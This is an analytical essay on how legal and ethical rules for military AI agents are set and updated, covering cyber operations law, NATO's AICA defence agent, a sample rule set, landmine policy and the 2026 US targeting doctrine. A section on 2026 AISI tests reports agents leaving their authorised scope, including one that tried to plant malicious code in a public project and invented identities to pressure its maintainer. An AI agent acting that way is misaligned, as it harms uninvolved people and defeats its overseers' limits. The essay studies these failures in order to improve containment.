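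Hanna does not say where the fifth law ranks among the others. Asimov put his version above all his other laws. If Hanna meant the same, a programmer would have to decide whether a regional blackout harms humanity. If the fifth law ranks last, it adds almost nothing, because whatever harms humanity nearly always harms individual people first.

A programmer could tell the agent to minimise expected deaths. It would then sacrifice the man to save the five, which may be right but is no longer Hanna's first law. The third law would also rarely affect the agent's decisions, because nearly every outage carries some small risk to life, and any such risk would outrank any amount of economic damage. Hanna points out that a long outage could do enough economic damage to affect national security. To take account of that, the agent would need a threshold below which it ignores a risk to life.

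The first law is also poorly suited to military service. An agent that keeps malware out of an air defence battery's computers helps the battery kill pilots, so a literal reading would require it to let the malware in. The phrase "all actions" has no geographical limit, so it could oblige the agent to break into a stranger's computer. Hanna offered the laws to expose dilemmas and did not claim they were complete. A usable set would need at least a threshold for harm and an authorised scope.

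### How networks differ from battlefields

Most hostile activity on networks happens outside armed conflict. Lucas (2013), in *Legal and Ethical Precepts Governing Emerging Military Technologies*, described it as mainly crime, espionage and sabotage. In peacetime, these fall under criminal law and the general rules between states, not the law of armed conflict. The *Tallinn Manual on the International Law Applicable to Cyber Warfare*, which experts wrote at the invitation of NATO's cyber defence centre, therefore has separate rules on countermeasures, the use of force and self-defence. An AI agent can hardly work out whether its country is at war, so people have to tell it which law applies.

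Civilian and military systems also share cables, servers and software. CCDCOE's *Military objectives* explains that these connections, and the spare routes built into networks, make it hard to apply the definition of a military objective. If traffic moves to another route when a server fails, destroying the server may bring no definite military advantage. A program may also copy itself to places its makers never intended, as happened with the Morris worm in 1988 and later with Stuxnet, which sabotaged Iranian nuclear equipment.

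Attackers usually work through other people's computers, which makes counterattacks risky. Suppose an AI agent traces an intrusion through three hijacked machines and identifies each link correctly 90 percent of the time. If its errors are independent, it finds the true source in about 73 percent of cases. In the other 27 percent, a counterattack would hit somebody uninvolved. A human analyst could spend a week checking the trace, but malware can spread through a network in seconds.

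### When a cyber operation is an attack

Article 49 of Additional Protocol I defines attacks as acts of violence against the adversary. The proportionality rule and most of the precautions apply only to attacks. Biggio and Kastelic (2026), in *International Humanitarian Law and Cyber Operations*, a report for the UN's disarmament research institute, counted 24 states whose published positions mentioned the question of which cyber operations count as attacks. Six took a restrictive view based on physical harm, 12 took a wider view, and six left the question open.

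Israel counts a cyber operation as an attack only if it is expected to cause death, injury or physical damage. In its view, switching off the power at a military airfield is an attack if this is likely to make an aircraft crash. France also includes any operation that stops the target from providing its service, even temporarily. The ICRC likewise includes an operation designed to disable a computer, whether by cyber or physical means. The *Tallinn Manual* defines an attack mainly by physical harm, but includes a loss of function if fixing it requires replacing physical components.

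Some states' positions are hard to classify. New Zealand refers to loss of functionality "equivalent to that caused by a kinetic attack". Biggio and Kastelic interpret this as permanent loss and treat the position as restrictive, whereas CCDCOE's *Attack (international humanitarian law)* lists New Zealand with France, Germany and Japan on the less restrictive side.

Only 11 states have commented on whether data is an object that the law can protect. Israel and Denmark say it isn't, because people can't see or touch it, though they accept that deleting data may be an attack if it foreseeably harms people or physical things. The *Tallinn Manual* also doesn't count data as an object. Seven states, including France, Germany and Costa Rica, say that data is an object, and two want further study. The ICRC calls the question unresolved but warns that the law would have a serious gap if it left essential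 civilian data, such as medical and tax records, unprotected.

Biggio and Kastelic show the consequences with malware aimed at the power supply of two data centres. One runs military simulations and the other stores social security records.

| Expected result | Restrictive view of attacks and data | Wider view of both |
|---|---|---|
| Fires damage the buildings and servers | An attack, but lost civilian data does not count as harm | An attack, and lost civilian data counts as harm |
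| Data disappears but nothing burns | Not an attack, so proportionality does not apply | An attack, so distinction, proportionality and precautions all apply |

The wider view can also lead attackers to use less destructive methods. If military software is a lawful target, Article 57 may require them to delete it instead of burning down the building that houses it, provided the advantage is similar.

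According to CCDCOE, even when an operation falls short of an attack, forces may direct it only against military objectives. Biggio and Kastelic agree in one passage, but in their example of deleted data, the only duty left is constant care. A programmer should follow the stricter version. If the agent checked its target only after classifying an action as an attack, then under the restrictive view of what counts as an attack, it could wipe a civilian bank's records without checking the target.

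### When hitting back breaches sovereignty

An active response, such as disabling the server from which an intrusion came, may affect a computer in a third country. A remote operation that causes severe destruction clearly violates another state's sovereignty, but CCDCOE's *Scenario 20* reports no agreement on which other remote operations do. Britain has argued since 2018 that sovereignty alone doesn't create a specific rule against cyber operations, and that the main peacetime limit is therefore the ban on coercive intervention. France took a much stricter position in 2019, that another state may breach French sovereignty simply by penetrating French systems. The second edition of the *Tallinn Manual*, published in 2017, set out several possible tests for a violation, including physical damage and loss of function.

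A state can sometimes justify such a response as a countermeasure, an otherwise unlawful act meant to make another state stop breaking the law. But it has to direct the countermeasure at the state responsible. An agent with a 27 percent chance of misidentifying the source would regularly fail to meet that condition, and a government could not excuse the mistake by saying that the software had to decide quickly.

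### A defence agent designed for NATO

Kott, Théron and colleagues (2019), in *Autonomous Intelligent Cyber-defense Agent (AICA) Reference Architecture Release 2.0*, describe an agent that a NATO research group designed for vehicles, ships and drones. The enemy may be jamming their radios, so the agent must be able to defend the onboard computers alone. It works in a loop:

1. Sensors collect data about the computer, the network and the agent itself.
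2. The agent compares these data with known patterns to decide whether something is wrong.
3. A planning component lists possible actions, predicts what each would lead to, and builds a tree of plans.
4. A selection component compares the plans for effectiveness, speed and risk, under policies written as rules or goals.
5. An execution component carries out the chosen plan and monitors the results.

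The rules of engagement allow destructive actions, such as deleting software, only on the computer where the agent resides. The agent may copy itself only between friendly computers, and only in exceptional, specified conditions. Human controllers should be able to observe, direct and modify it whenever communications permit. Kott and colleagues accept that the agent may break a friendly computer, and would weigh that risk against the deaths the enemy could cause if the agent did nothing. Hanna's first law does not allow this kind of comparison.

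Most of the rules therefore enter at the fourth step, which is a weak place for a prohibition. If a policy is only one goal among several, a plan that violates it might still be selected because it scores well on speed and effectiveness. In urgent cases, the selection component also picks from the first few plans it receives. A separate check between selection and execution, like Arkin's governor, would be harder for other goals to override.

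An appendix follows one agent through 28 seconds, with illustrative timings. The agent detects malware after 0.2 seconds and requests instructions from its command post. By the third second it has no reply, so it queries two neighbouring agents. At ten seconds it stops waiting, and at twelve it isolates the malware. One neighbour then replies late, with an invalid signature. The agent infers that the enemy has compromised this neighbour, and by the end it has overwritten the neighbour with a copy of itself.

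A person could hardly read the first message in three seconds, let alone answer it. The ending is more troubling because the agent takes a destructive action on another computer, which appears to break the design's own rule. An invalid signature is also weak evidence, since an enemy could send forged replies to trick healthy agents into destroying one another.

The appendix notes that learning could weaken a rule. An agent required to ask headquarters might learn to stop asking if its requests usually go unanswered. The appendix also proposes boundary rules, under which an agent that finds it is outside its intended network must remove itself. Both kinds of rule need to be kept where the learning component can't change them.

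In 2021, an international group built a first prototype that could respond to a reported attack with a defensive action, according to *Case Study A* (Blakely, Horsthemke and colleagues, 2023). Blakely, Billings and colleagues then tested whether a prototype helped human operators (*Evaluation of an Autonomous Intelligent Cyberdefense Agent at NATO Cyber Coalition Exercise*). Six teams took part in the 2022 exercise, and their tasks included monitoring a simulated local power grid.

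### A sample rule set

The following rules are invented. They are for an agent that defends an army supply depot's network, which has a link to a civilian hospital.

| Part | Rule |
|---|---|
| Authorised scope | The 400 computers on a signed list, for 30 days. No other computer is in scope, even if it is attacking one of the 400. |
| Permitted without asking | Record activity, quarantine a file, block a connection for up to ten minutes, or isolate one computer that runs no essential service. |
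| Forbidden | Change anything on a computer outside the list, contact outsiders, create accounts, copy itself, or edit its own rules and logs. |
| Limits on effects | Isolate no more than five computers at once. Take only actions that an operator can undo within 15 minutes. Never interrupt medical, water, power or emergency services. |
| Ask a human | If no permitted action would stop the intruder, if an action would exceed a limit, or if civilians may depend on a service. |
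| No answer in 30 seconds | Take the permitted action that disrupts least. Never treat silence as approval. |

Suppose an intruder has hijacked a hospital computer and is using the link to reach the depot. Closing the link is the quickest defence, but the hospital also uses it to order blood. Under these rules, the agent blocks the hijacked computer's connection and asks the duty officer whether to close the link. If nobody answers and the intruder moves to a second hospital computer, the agent blocks that one too, and isolates the depot server under attack if that server runs no essential service. The hospital keeps its blood supply, though the depot may still lose its delivery schedule.

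Whoever wrote the table made that choice. The law on attacks would not have settled it, because closing a link on one's own side is not an act of violence against the adversary. If the depot were about to supply a unit under fire, the officer might decide to close the link after all.

### Defensive and offensive agents

Hanna expected offensive and defensive agents to need different guidelines but left the offensive ones for later. The depot's agent works on computers that its owner controls and can list in advance. An offensive agent enters somebody else's network, where it must identify military objectives from incomplete information and may be unable to undo any damage it does. Its rules would need an expiry date and a check on each new computer it reaches.

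When in doubt, an offensive agent can stop and delete itself, but a defensive one needs a small, reversible action to fall back on. The need for speed is a better argument for autonomy in defence than in offence, because officers usually plan offensive operations well in advance and can approve the targets and effects before they start. However, officers may lose contact with an offensive agent once it is inside an isolated network.

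"Active defence" blurs the distinction between defence and offence. Kott and colleagues want their agent to annoy and identify attackers, and "under some circumstances, even attack". The rule that confines destructive actions to the agent's own computer allows a trap there but not a counterattack on the intruder's computer. A counterattack should fall under the offensive rules, whatever the agent's owner calls it.

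### What agents did in 2026

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body, has published the most detailed account of agents leaving their authorised scope. Its *Incident Report* (2026) covers 122 test runs in which agents had to solve a security challenge on a simulated network. In ten of these runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations.

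| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused. AISI found no resulting harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters, so the percentages are not failure rates for ordinary use. The runs also weren't independent, because some agents reused what earlier ones had left behind.

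Some of the limits were also unstated. AISI had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people or to limit their use of the internet, and some faulty instructions led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. This supports spelling out what is forbidden, as the depot's rules do. But some agents broke the limits even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly.

Follow-up work published in October suggests that explaining the situation would not have been enough. Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*, reports that when Anthropic replayed the incident from a particular point in the record, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 percent of replays, compared with 0 to 13 percent for three other models. The rate from a fresh start could be much lower. AISI also told Mythos 5 repeatedly that its target was a real person unconnected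 with the test. According to The Indian Express' *UK's AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people* (2026), the model often agreed that going ahead would be harmful and then went ahead. That experiment tested whether facts about the target would restrain the model, not whether an explicit prohibition would.

Other developers have had similar incidents. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses 'likely' to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that OpenAI notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents, while Anthropic disclosed two events and Meta and Google one each. These figures can't be used to rank the companies, because OpenAI's is a count of organisations and the others are counts of events, and all depend on what the companies noticed and disclosed.

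In voluntary guidance issued on 16 October, American security agencies called such cases "control incidents". Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* summarises the guidance, which defines a control incident as a significant action by a highly capable agent that breaches the limits on its task or on human oversight without anyone directing it to. The article adds that permission to use a tool doesn't authorise every use of it. An authorised scope that listed only computers and tools would therefore not rule out an agent using a permitted internet connection to deceive a stranger.

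Limits that rely on an agent's lack of skill are also getting weaker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a test, reported by AISI in December, in which two newer OpenAI models took control of a hardened simulated company network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had no human defenders, and a configuration mistake gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

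None of these agents was a military system, and a narrower program might never search for such routes. But AISI's lesson that containment should not depend on a model obeying its limits also applies to armed forces. Network controls that the agent can't alter should therefore also enforce the scope set in the depot's rules. That will be difficult for the NATO design because its execution component has administrator rights on its own computer, so the controls would have to run on separate hardware.

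### The same principles or separate rules

Red Cross lawyers Gisel, Rodenhäuser and Dörmann think existing law is the right place to start. In *Twenty years on* (2020), they say the law of armed conflict undoubtedly regulates cyber operations during a war, as it does all other weapons and methods, new or old. Lucas would extend existing law by analogy. He argues that a lawful mission stays lawful if only the technology changes, unless the new technology is itself prohibited. He thinks machines don't need to be ethical, only safe, reliable and programmed to follow the law and their orders.

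The best reason for keeping the same principles for AI cyber systems is that governments with two codes would be tempted to choose the looser one. If the rules for hacking a power station were weaker than the rules for bombing it, a commander could legally black out a city by computer when it would be illegal to do so with a missile.

But an analogy works only if people agree on which similarity matters. Burning a paper archive of land records destroys a civilian object. Deleting the digital version leaves landowners with the same problem, so the ICRC would want the law to protect it, while Israel and Denmark would point out that nothing tangible is gone. Programmers can't settle this by reasoning from old cases, so states have to supply the definitions. They can discuss those definitions and possible new obligations in a permanent UN forum that began work in 2026.

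There is a stronger case for writing separate rules into the machine than for writing them into the law. Several of the depot's rules, such as those on the agent creating accounts and copying itself, have no close counterpart in the treaty articles on targeting. A defensive agent also does much of its work in peacetime or on its own side's computers, where those articles don't apply. Programmers can add these rules without weakening the law of armed conflict.

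Strict machine rules could also let allies who disagree about the law share an agent. An agent whose rules treat any loss of function as an attack and civilian data as an object will satisfy both France and Denmark on those two points. But Danish forces would have to give up some operations Denmark considers lawful.

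## How national circumstances change the rules

Strict rules for machines can satisfy two allies only until one of them changes its law or policy. Hanna expected national circumstances to change these rules. Since 2014, American and European governments have tightened some of the relevant rules and loosened others, mostly for reasons unrelated to machines.

### The doubt rule

In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its rule on people and objects whose military status is in doubt. Under the December 2016 text of its *Law of War Manual*, customary law contained "no legal presumption of civilian status", and no rule stopped commanders in doubtful cases from acting on the information they had. Under the 2023 text, commanders must presume that a person or object is protected from attack "unless the information available at the time indicates" that it is a military objective.

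The old text reflected fears that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows, and that enemy fighters would exploit it by hiding among civilians. In *2023 DoD Manual Revision* (2023), a series of blog posts on Articles of War, Michael Meier, the Army's senior civilian adviser on the law of war, defended the new text as correcting a legal error. Several experts had called the old position clearly mistaken, and in March 2022 Caroline Krass, the Pentagon's general counsel, had promised a congressional committee that she would review it. Meier added that the new text matched the views of close allies and what American forces already did.

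Hitoshi Nasu and Sean Watts, who teach law at West Point, argued in the same Articles of War series that the new rule goes further than the treaty. Article 50 of Additional Protocol I presumes a person to be a civilian only "in case of doubt", and Britain applies the rule only to substantial doubt. The treaty's presumption for objects covers those normally used for civilian purposes, such as houses and schools, but not vehicles or communications facilities. The American presumption applies from the outset to every person and every object. Nasu and Watts worried that it would make soldiers hesitate in combat, and Lawfire's *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) warned that it could endanger civilians as well as troops.

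A drone's confidence score can hide the difference between the old and new American texts. Sensor evidence changes the odds that a lorry is military as follows:

$$\text{odds after looking} = \text{odds before looking} \times L$$

*L* is how many times more likely the image would be if the lorry were military than if it were civilian. On a road where 19 in 20 lorries are military, a blurred image that fits both kinds equally well has an *L* of 1, so the odds that the lorry is military stay at 19 to 1, a probability of 0.95. In a town where one lorry in ten is military, a sharp image with an *L* of 171 also produces odds of 19 to 1. A program that attacks at a probability of 0.95 would attack both lorries, although the blurred image gives no evidence about whether the lorry on the road is military.

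A programmer could have tried to defend both attacks under the old text, although speculation alone was never enough. The attack on the road is much harder to defend under the new text, which rules out attacking a man just because he is of military age. Judging a lorry by the other traffic is a similar inference. The programmer should therefore set a minimum for *L* as well as for the final score, but the manual gives no number for either. One lawyer with targeting experience wrote in Articles of War that it would be unthinkable to advise a commander to apply the presumption without being able to say how much certainty overcomes it.

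Arkin's governor would need little rewriting because it already prevents the weapon from firing without a positive identification, whereas a weapon that attacked everything it did not recognise as civilian would have to change completely.

Even a correctly coded presumption depends on accurate data. On 28 February 2026, American missiles hit a girls' school in Minab, Iran. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, put the death toll at 157 or more, including 120 schoolchildren. According to Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails*, a preliminary American inquiry blamed outdated intelligence. The building had once belonged to the naval base next door, and the Defense Intelligence Agency still listed it as military about ten years after a fence separated the two. Investigators were looking into whether an AI tool had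 contributed, which officials thought unlikely.

The presumption probably failed to protect the school because the agency's label left the targeting officers with no doubt. A machine following the 2023 rule and given the same label would have made the same mistake. A programmer could reduce this risk by making labels expire, so that a building nobody has checked recently counts as civilian again. The Pentagon does not appear to have revised the doubt rule since 2023, and Just Security's analysis of the strike still cited the paragraph.

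### Landmines

A landmine is arguably the simplest autonomous weapon, since it attacks whoever steps on it long after the soldier who laid it has left. American presidents have reversed the policy on anti-personnel mines, which target people rather than vehicles, three times since Barack Obama restricted them in 2014. The last column of the table shows how each policy would apply to an imaginary American drone ordered to lay self-destructing anti-personnel mines in Poland.

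| Policy | Where US forces may use the mines | Stated reason | What the drone should do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, 2014 | Only on the Korean peninsula | Moving closer to the mine ban treaty | Refuse |
| Trump, January 2020 | Anywhere a combatant commander approves | Current operational challenges | Lay them, with approval |
| Biden, June 2022 | Only on the Korean peninsula | Alignment with the treaty after a policy review | Refuse |
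| Trump, December 2025 | Anywhere a combatant commander approves | A more dangerous security environment | Lay them, with approval |

Combatant commanders are the officers who run American operations in a region or field. A drone programmed to follow American policy as it stood in 2014, and never updated, would have been stricter than the policy required from 2020, correct again from 2022, and too strict again from December 2025. One programmed to follow the 2020 policy would have violated the rules for more than three years, from 2022 to December 2025.

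The two Trump policies on mines are very similar. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Defense Secretary Mark Esper was confident commanders could "properly determine when it is necessary and appropriate" to use mines. Pete Hegseth's memo (Department of War, 2025) repeats that sentence almost word for word. The memo's interim policy bans mines that stay active indefinitely and requires every mine to destroy itself within 30 days, with a backup that deactivates it if self-destruction fails. Hegseth asked for a recommendation on a permanent policy within 90 days, by 2 March 2026, but no final version has been found.

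Officials said in 2020 that an American anti-personnel mine had a 6 in 1 million chance of remaining active after its set period. If that is right, fewer than one in 100,000 mines would on average remain active after that period, but any of them could kill a farmer during it. Amnesty International USA's *Reversal of U.S. Landmine Ban Endangers Civilians and Undermines Human Rights Globally* (2025) objects that the mines are inherently indiscriminate, an objection that a timer does not address.

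Biden also departed from his own policy, which barred most transfers of anti-personnel mines to other countries, when he approved two shipments to Ukraine in late 2024. The Stimson Center's *Biden's Disturbing Legacy on Landmines* places them twelve days apart. *U.S. to Supply Landmines to Ukraine* (Mutalov, 2024) quotes Defence Secretary Lloyd Austin as saying that the Ukrainians needed things that could slow the Russians down.

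Five European states left the mine ban treaty. On 18 March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended withdrawal because of the growing military threat from Russia and Belarus, and Finland soon followed for similar reasons. The withdrawals took effect six months after each state gave notice, on 27 December 2025 for the three Baltic states, 10 January 2026 for Finland and 20 February 2026 for Poland. They were the first in the treaty's history, according to *Global Landmine Ban Treaty Faces Greatest Threat in Decades as Casualties Surge*, a Common Dreams article on the campaigners' annual Landmine Monitor. Poland is moving to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines.

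On 19 February, a Polish minelaying vehicle programmed to follow the treaty would have been right to refuse an order to lay anti-personnel mines. By the next morning, that rule would have been out of date. Its engineers could not delete every rule about mines, however, because Poland still belongs to an older protocol that restricts them. For example, the protocol requires anti-personnel mines delivered from a distance to be able to self-destruct.

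The same vehicle would pose a harder problem if Ukraine used it. Ukraine tried to suspend the Mine Ban Treaty while at war, but the other members rejected this. Arms Control Today's *Countries Leave Mine Ban Treaty* explains that the treaty has no provision for suspension and allows withdrawal only for countries that are not in an armed conflict. Ukraine has used mines anyway. A Ukrainian vehicle programmed not to lay mines would therefore follow the law while its government broke it. But the government controls the software and could remove the restriction.

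### The 2026 targeting doctrine

The Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedure for choosing what to attack, in April 2026 without announcing it. Bloomberg read the document and described it in June in a report carried by NDTV. The text is not classified, but the Pentagon has not released it. The only public version dates from 2018, so outsiders cannot compare the new text with the September 2024 version it replaced.

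According to Bloomberg, the doctrine states that a human currently initiates each action, but a new chapter on the future of targeting describes future "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The stated reasons are the speed of future warfare and rivals' progress in AI, which may require "completely autonomous systems". The doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human oversight and leaves commanders responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use.

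A Joint Staff spokesperson called the revisions significant and said they came out of a multi-year process that drew on exercises and wargames. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. This statement is compatible with the doctrine because the new chapter is about future systems and is more a forecast than a rule. Directive 3000.09 still applies to the weapons themselves.

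If the forecast came true, the software would change mainly in what it does when nobody answers. Suppose a targeting system proposes 12 strikes a minute and an officer needs 20 seconds to examine each one. A system coded for current practice waits for her approval, so at most three strikes a minute go ahead. A system coded for human monitoring carries out each strike unless she objects, so all 12 may go ahead, nine of them without her having looked. The officer's screen and button could stay the same. The depot's cyber agent had a rule never to treat silence as approval, and human monitoring would reverse that rule for weapons.

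### What caused the changes

Wartime experience can also change the rules. In 2022, after years of civilian deaths in Afghanistan and Iraq, the Pentagon set up its Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response programme. ProPublica's *Empty Seat* describes the programme's plans for a centre to collect data on strikes and for advisers in the regional commands. The Netherlands, which helped the United States take the idea to other countries, was dealing with civilian deaths from one of its own air strikes. In 2015 Dutch bombs had ignited a munitions depot in Iraq and killed at least 70 civilians. The public did not learn this until 2019.

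Hegseth dismantled the American programme after taking office in 2025. The Hill reported that in the same year he widened the range of people American forces could target in air strikes outside the main war zones. Under Obama and Biden, such strikes had focused on the senior leaders of terrorist groups. A drone that checked its targets against a list of leaders would now block some attacks that its commanders are allowed to order. Dismantling the programme might also leave fewer people to notice that a school was missing from the drone's map, even though the drone's code would stay the same.

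| Change | Direction | Most likely main cause |
|---|---|---|
| Doubt rule, 2023 | Stricter | Legal correction |
| American mine policy, 2020 and 2025 | Looser | Change of government |
| American mine policy, 2022 | Stricter | Change of government |
| Mines for Ukraine, 2024 | Looser | New threat |
| European withdrawals, 2025 and 2026 | Looser | New threat |
| Civilian-harm programme, 2022 | Stricter | Wartime experience |
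| End of that programme and wider targeting, 2025 | Looser | Change of government |
| Targeting doctrine, 2026 | Looser, if carried out | New technology |

The reasons officials give for changing a rule are not always the causes. Hegseth cited a dangerous world when he loosened the mine policy, but Esper had issued much the same policy two years before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. The change of government therefore explains the American reversals better than the threat does. The threat better explains Biden's shipments, because the president had not changed, and the European withdrawals, because five governments reached the same decision within months. Officials did not give changing public opinion, Hanna's other cause, as a main reason.

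If a government loosens a rule, a machine that still has the old one will not carry out some attacks that are now lawful. This may lead to deaths on its own side but will rarely be a crime. If the government tightens the rule, the machine will keep doing what is now forbidden. A force with limited time should therefore install the stricter rules first.

### Whether practice changes the rules before anyone debates them

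All the changes in the table left some official trace. Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss, two political scientists, think that norms can also change without one. In *Autonomous weapons systems and changing norms in international relations* (2018), they argued that ideas of what is appropriate in war grow out of the way armies develop and use weapons, as well as out of law and public debate. In outline, the process works like this:

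1. An army adopts a weapon because it is fast or effective.
2. The weapon's design and the crew's routines determine how much a person does before it fires.
3. Other armies buy similar weapons and copy the routines.
4. When diplomats meet to discuss how much human control is enough, many of them already regard the existing amount as normal.

Air defence is the most plausible example. Crews have supervised largely automatic guns and missile batteries for decades, and few governments would now accept a treaty banning those systems.

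The landmine cases fit the argument badly. Presidents and defence secretaries announced the American reversals, and the European parliaments voted on withdrawal. When Ukraine used mines despite the treaty, the other members restated the rule instead of changing it to match the practice.

The doubt rule also changed after a public argument, which Lawfare traces to criticism from legal experts and members of Congress. But if Meier is right, American forces were already presuming civilian status while their manual denied that the law required it. Practice would then have come before the rule change, as Bode and Huelss expect, and would have been stricter than the written rule at the time, so their argument can also apply to practice that favours restraint.

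The targeting doctrine fits the argument in its lack of open debate but not in its order of events. If the Pentagon's reply is accurate, the department wrote down its expectations about AI before any system acted on them. Practice may have moved further than the reply suggests, but outsiders can hardly check. Four and a half months after the Minab strike, Woodcock and Dorsey noted that the Pentagon had still issued no official statement on it. Records of how long officers spend on each proposed target, and how often they reject one, would test the argument much better.

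The choice of targets in current wars supports Bode and Huelss more strongly. In July 2026 Ukrainian drones struck two warehouses of Wildberries, a Russian online retailer, and killed eight employees. President Zelensky said the warehouses supplied components for military drones. Just Security's *When Civilian Infrastructure Becomes a Lawful Target* explains that the warehouses were military objectives if they regularly sent such parts to the army, but not if they only stocked electronics that the army might buy. It also describes attacks on oil facilities, bridges and power plants in the wars in Ukraine and Iran, and concludes that the warring parties seem tempted to stretch the definition of a military objective.

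No treaty conference has changed that definition. The United States has long claimed that it also covers things that sustain a war economically, such as oil that a government exports to pay for its army. Most states reject this. If attacks on export terminals became routine and other governments stopped objecting, the American view could spread without a vote, and a programmer might move oil terminals from the protected list to the target list because everyone else had. The number of attacks alone would not show how far the norm had moved, because some may be lawful under the ordinary definition, such as an attack on a refinery that fuels enemy tanks.

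### Adaptation or loosening

Defenders of the looser rules see them as an adaptation to a more dangerous world. States adopted the mine ban in 1997, when few Europeans expected an invasion, and Russia never joined. In his memo, Hegseth argues that mines let a smaller force slow a larger one and channel it into places where defenders can concentrate their fire. If Finland kept the ban and lost a town as a result, it would have protected Russian soldiers at the expense of Finnish civilians. The five European states also left openly, with notice, and before they were at war.

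Critics answer that limits on weapons are meant to hold in a crisis. According to the Landmine Monitor, mines killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, and at least 84 percent of them were civilians. The withdrawals cannot have caused this toll, since the earliest took effect four days before the year ended. But the toll does show that civilians are likely to suffer if the new minefields outlast the danger from Russia.

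Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) more broadly accuses Hegseth of deliberately and systematically weakening the safeguards meant to keep American forces within the law. It notes that he replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. The Pentagon told ProPublica that it considers civilian protection in all phases of planning and remains committed to its responsibilities.

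The end of the civilian-harm programme is the hardest change to defend as adaptation. Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026) reports that Hegseth asked the top commanders about cutting the programme and they advised him to keep it. If it had seriously hampered operations, these officers would have had the most reason to want it gone. Defense One also reports that American forces have killed hundreds of noncombatants since the cuts and that the Pentagon may partly restore the programme. The deaths are weaker evidence than the officers' advice, because the war with Iran would have killed civilians under the old programme too.

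The American mine policy is harder to judge. Hegseth kept the 30-day limit, which is stricter in some respects than the protocol requires, and this suggests that he wasn't only trying to remove restraints. But his memo ended Biden's policy and then gave the military 45 days to identify what it could not do without more mines. If a military need had prompted the change, he would more naturally have ordered the study first.

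Nobody outside the Pentagon can yet judge the targeting doctrine in this way. The doctrine states that AI in targeting requires "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but according to Bloomberg it does not include any.

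## How a changed rule reaches a system in service

A new manual or doctrine has no effect on a drone's behavior until someone rewrites the drone's software or its operators' orders. Hanna wanted an ethical life cycle to make such revisions routine, but he did not design one. Similarly, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026), in *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, list life-cycle oversight among the ways to reduce the risks of military AI and call for a legal and ethical framework that evolves with the technology.

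The United States already has procedures for most of the stages, although nobody designed them as a single cycle. Three measures from 2026 affect the timing of these stages. In June the White House memorandum NSPM-11 ordered a yearly review of Directive 3000.09. The Department of War's *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September, governs how the armed forces build, test and update nearly all their software, including embedded systems. ExecutiveGov reports that Hegseth signed a memo on 28 September to speed up approval of systems that defend against drones.

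| Step | Question | Closest American procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Could the rule now be wrong? | Yearly review of Directive 3000.09 |
| Authority | Who may change it? | Depends on the document; no single owner of machine rules found |
| Redrafting | What should the machine do instead? | Revision of manuals and doctrine; no procedure found for turning the new text into code |
| Testing | Does the new version do it? | Software instruction |
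| Legal review | May forces use the new version? | Weapons review |
| Release | How does it reach every unit? | Software acquisition pathway |
| Monitoring | Does it work in the field? | Software instruction |
| Withdrawal | When must the old version stop? | None found |

### Deciding that a rule must change

NSPM-11 gives progress in AI as the reason for reviewing Directive 3000.09 every year, and it tells agency heads to review related guidance yearly for the same reason. Reviewers could also consider a change in the law, a new threat or a shift in public belief, but the memorandum doesn't tell them to look for one. Hanna's two causes of change are therefore not among its reasons for review.

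A register linking each machine rule to the legal text it is based on would fill part of this gap. When lawyers revised the manual's paragraph on doubt, for example, the register would list every drone, gun and cyber agent whose software depended on that paragraph.

It is also unclear who may change a machine rule. The software instruction delegates decisions to "the lowest practical level" and lets small teams make technical choices. A programmer could reasonably regard a confidence threshold as a technical choice, but lowering it from 0.95 to 0.90 doubles the weapon's permitted error rate. The instruction requires a person to approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions, but that person can be another engineer.

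Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the Pentagon wants to bring its scattered drone efforts under one four-star headquarters, with an initial capability by 1 October 2027. Such a headquarters could keep one register for all the services and order every unit to update on the same day. It would be under pressure to keep its drones flying, so lawyers outside it should approve any change that loosens a rule.

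### From new text to new software

The Pentagon's last two known revisions of its targeting doctrine came 19 months apart, in September 2024 and April 2026. According to NDTV, a Joint Staff spokesperson said one of the key updates in the second was a greater focus on reducing civilian harm. The software instruction calls for "measurable and testable requirements", so somebody has to turn that focus into a specific rule, for example that a drone must look at a vehicle from two angles before it fires. The instruction's reference list includes neither Directive 3000.09 nor the Pentagon's law-of-war directive, so a software team could easily follow the instruction closely without reading the rules on targeting.

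Testing is the best developed step. The armed forces must define performance benchmarks for each AI capability, verify them before deployment and monitor them during use. The instruction treats testing as one of several "continuous activities, not final gates", and calls for software to run as many tests as practical after every code change. NSPM-11 also gave intelligence and defence officials 120 days, until 3 October, to submit standard methods for testing national security AI.

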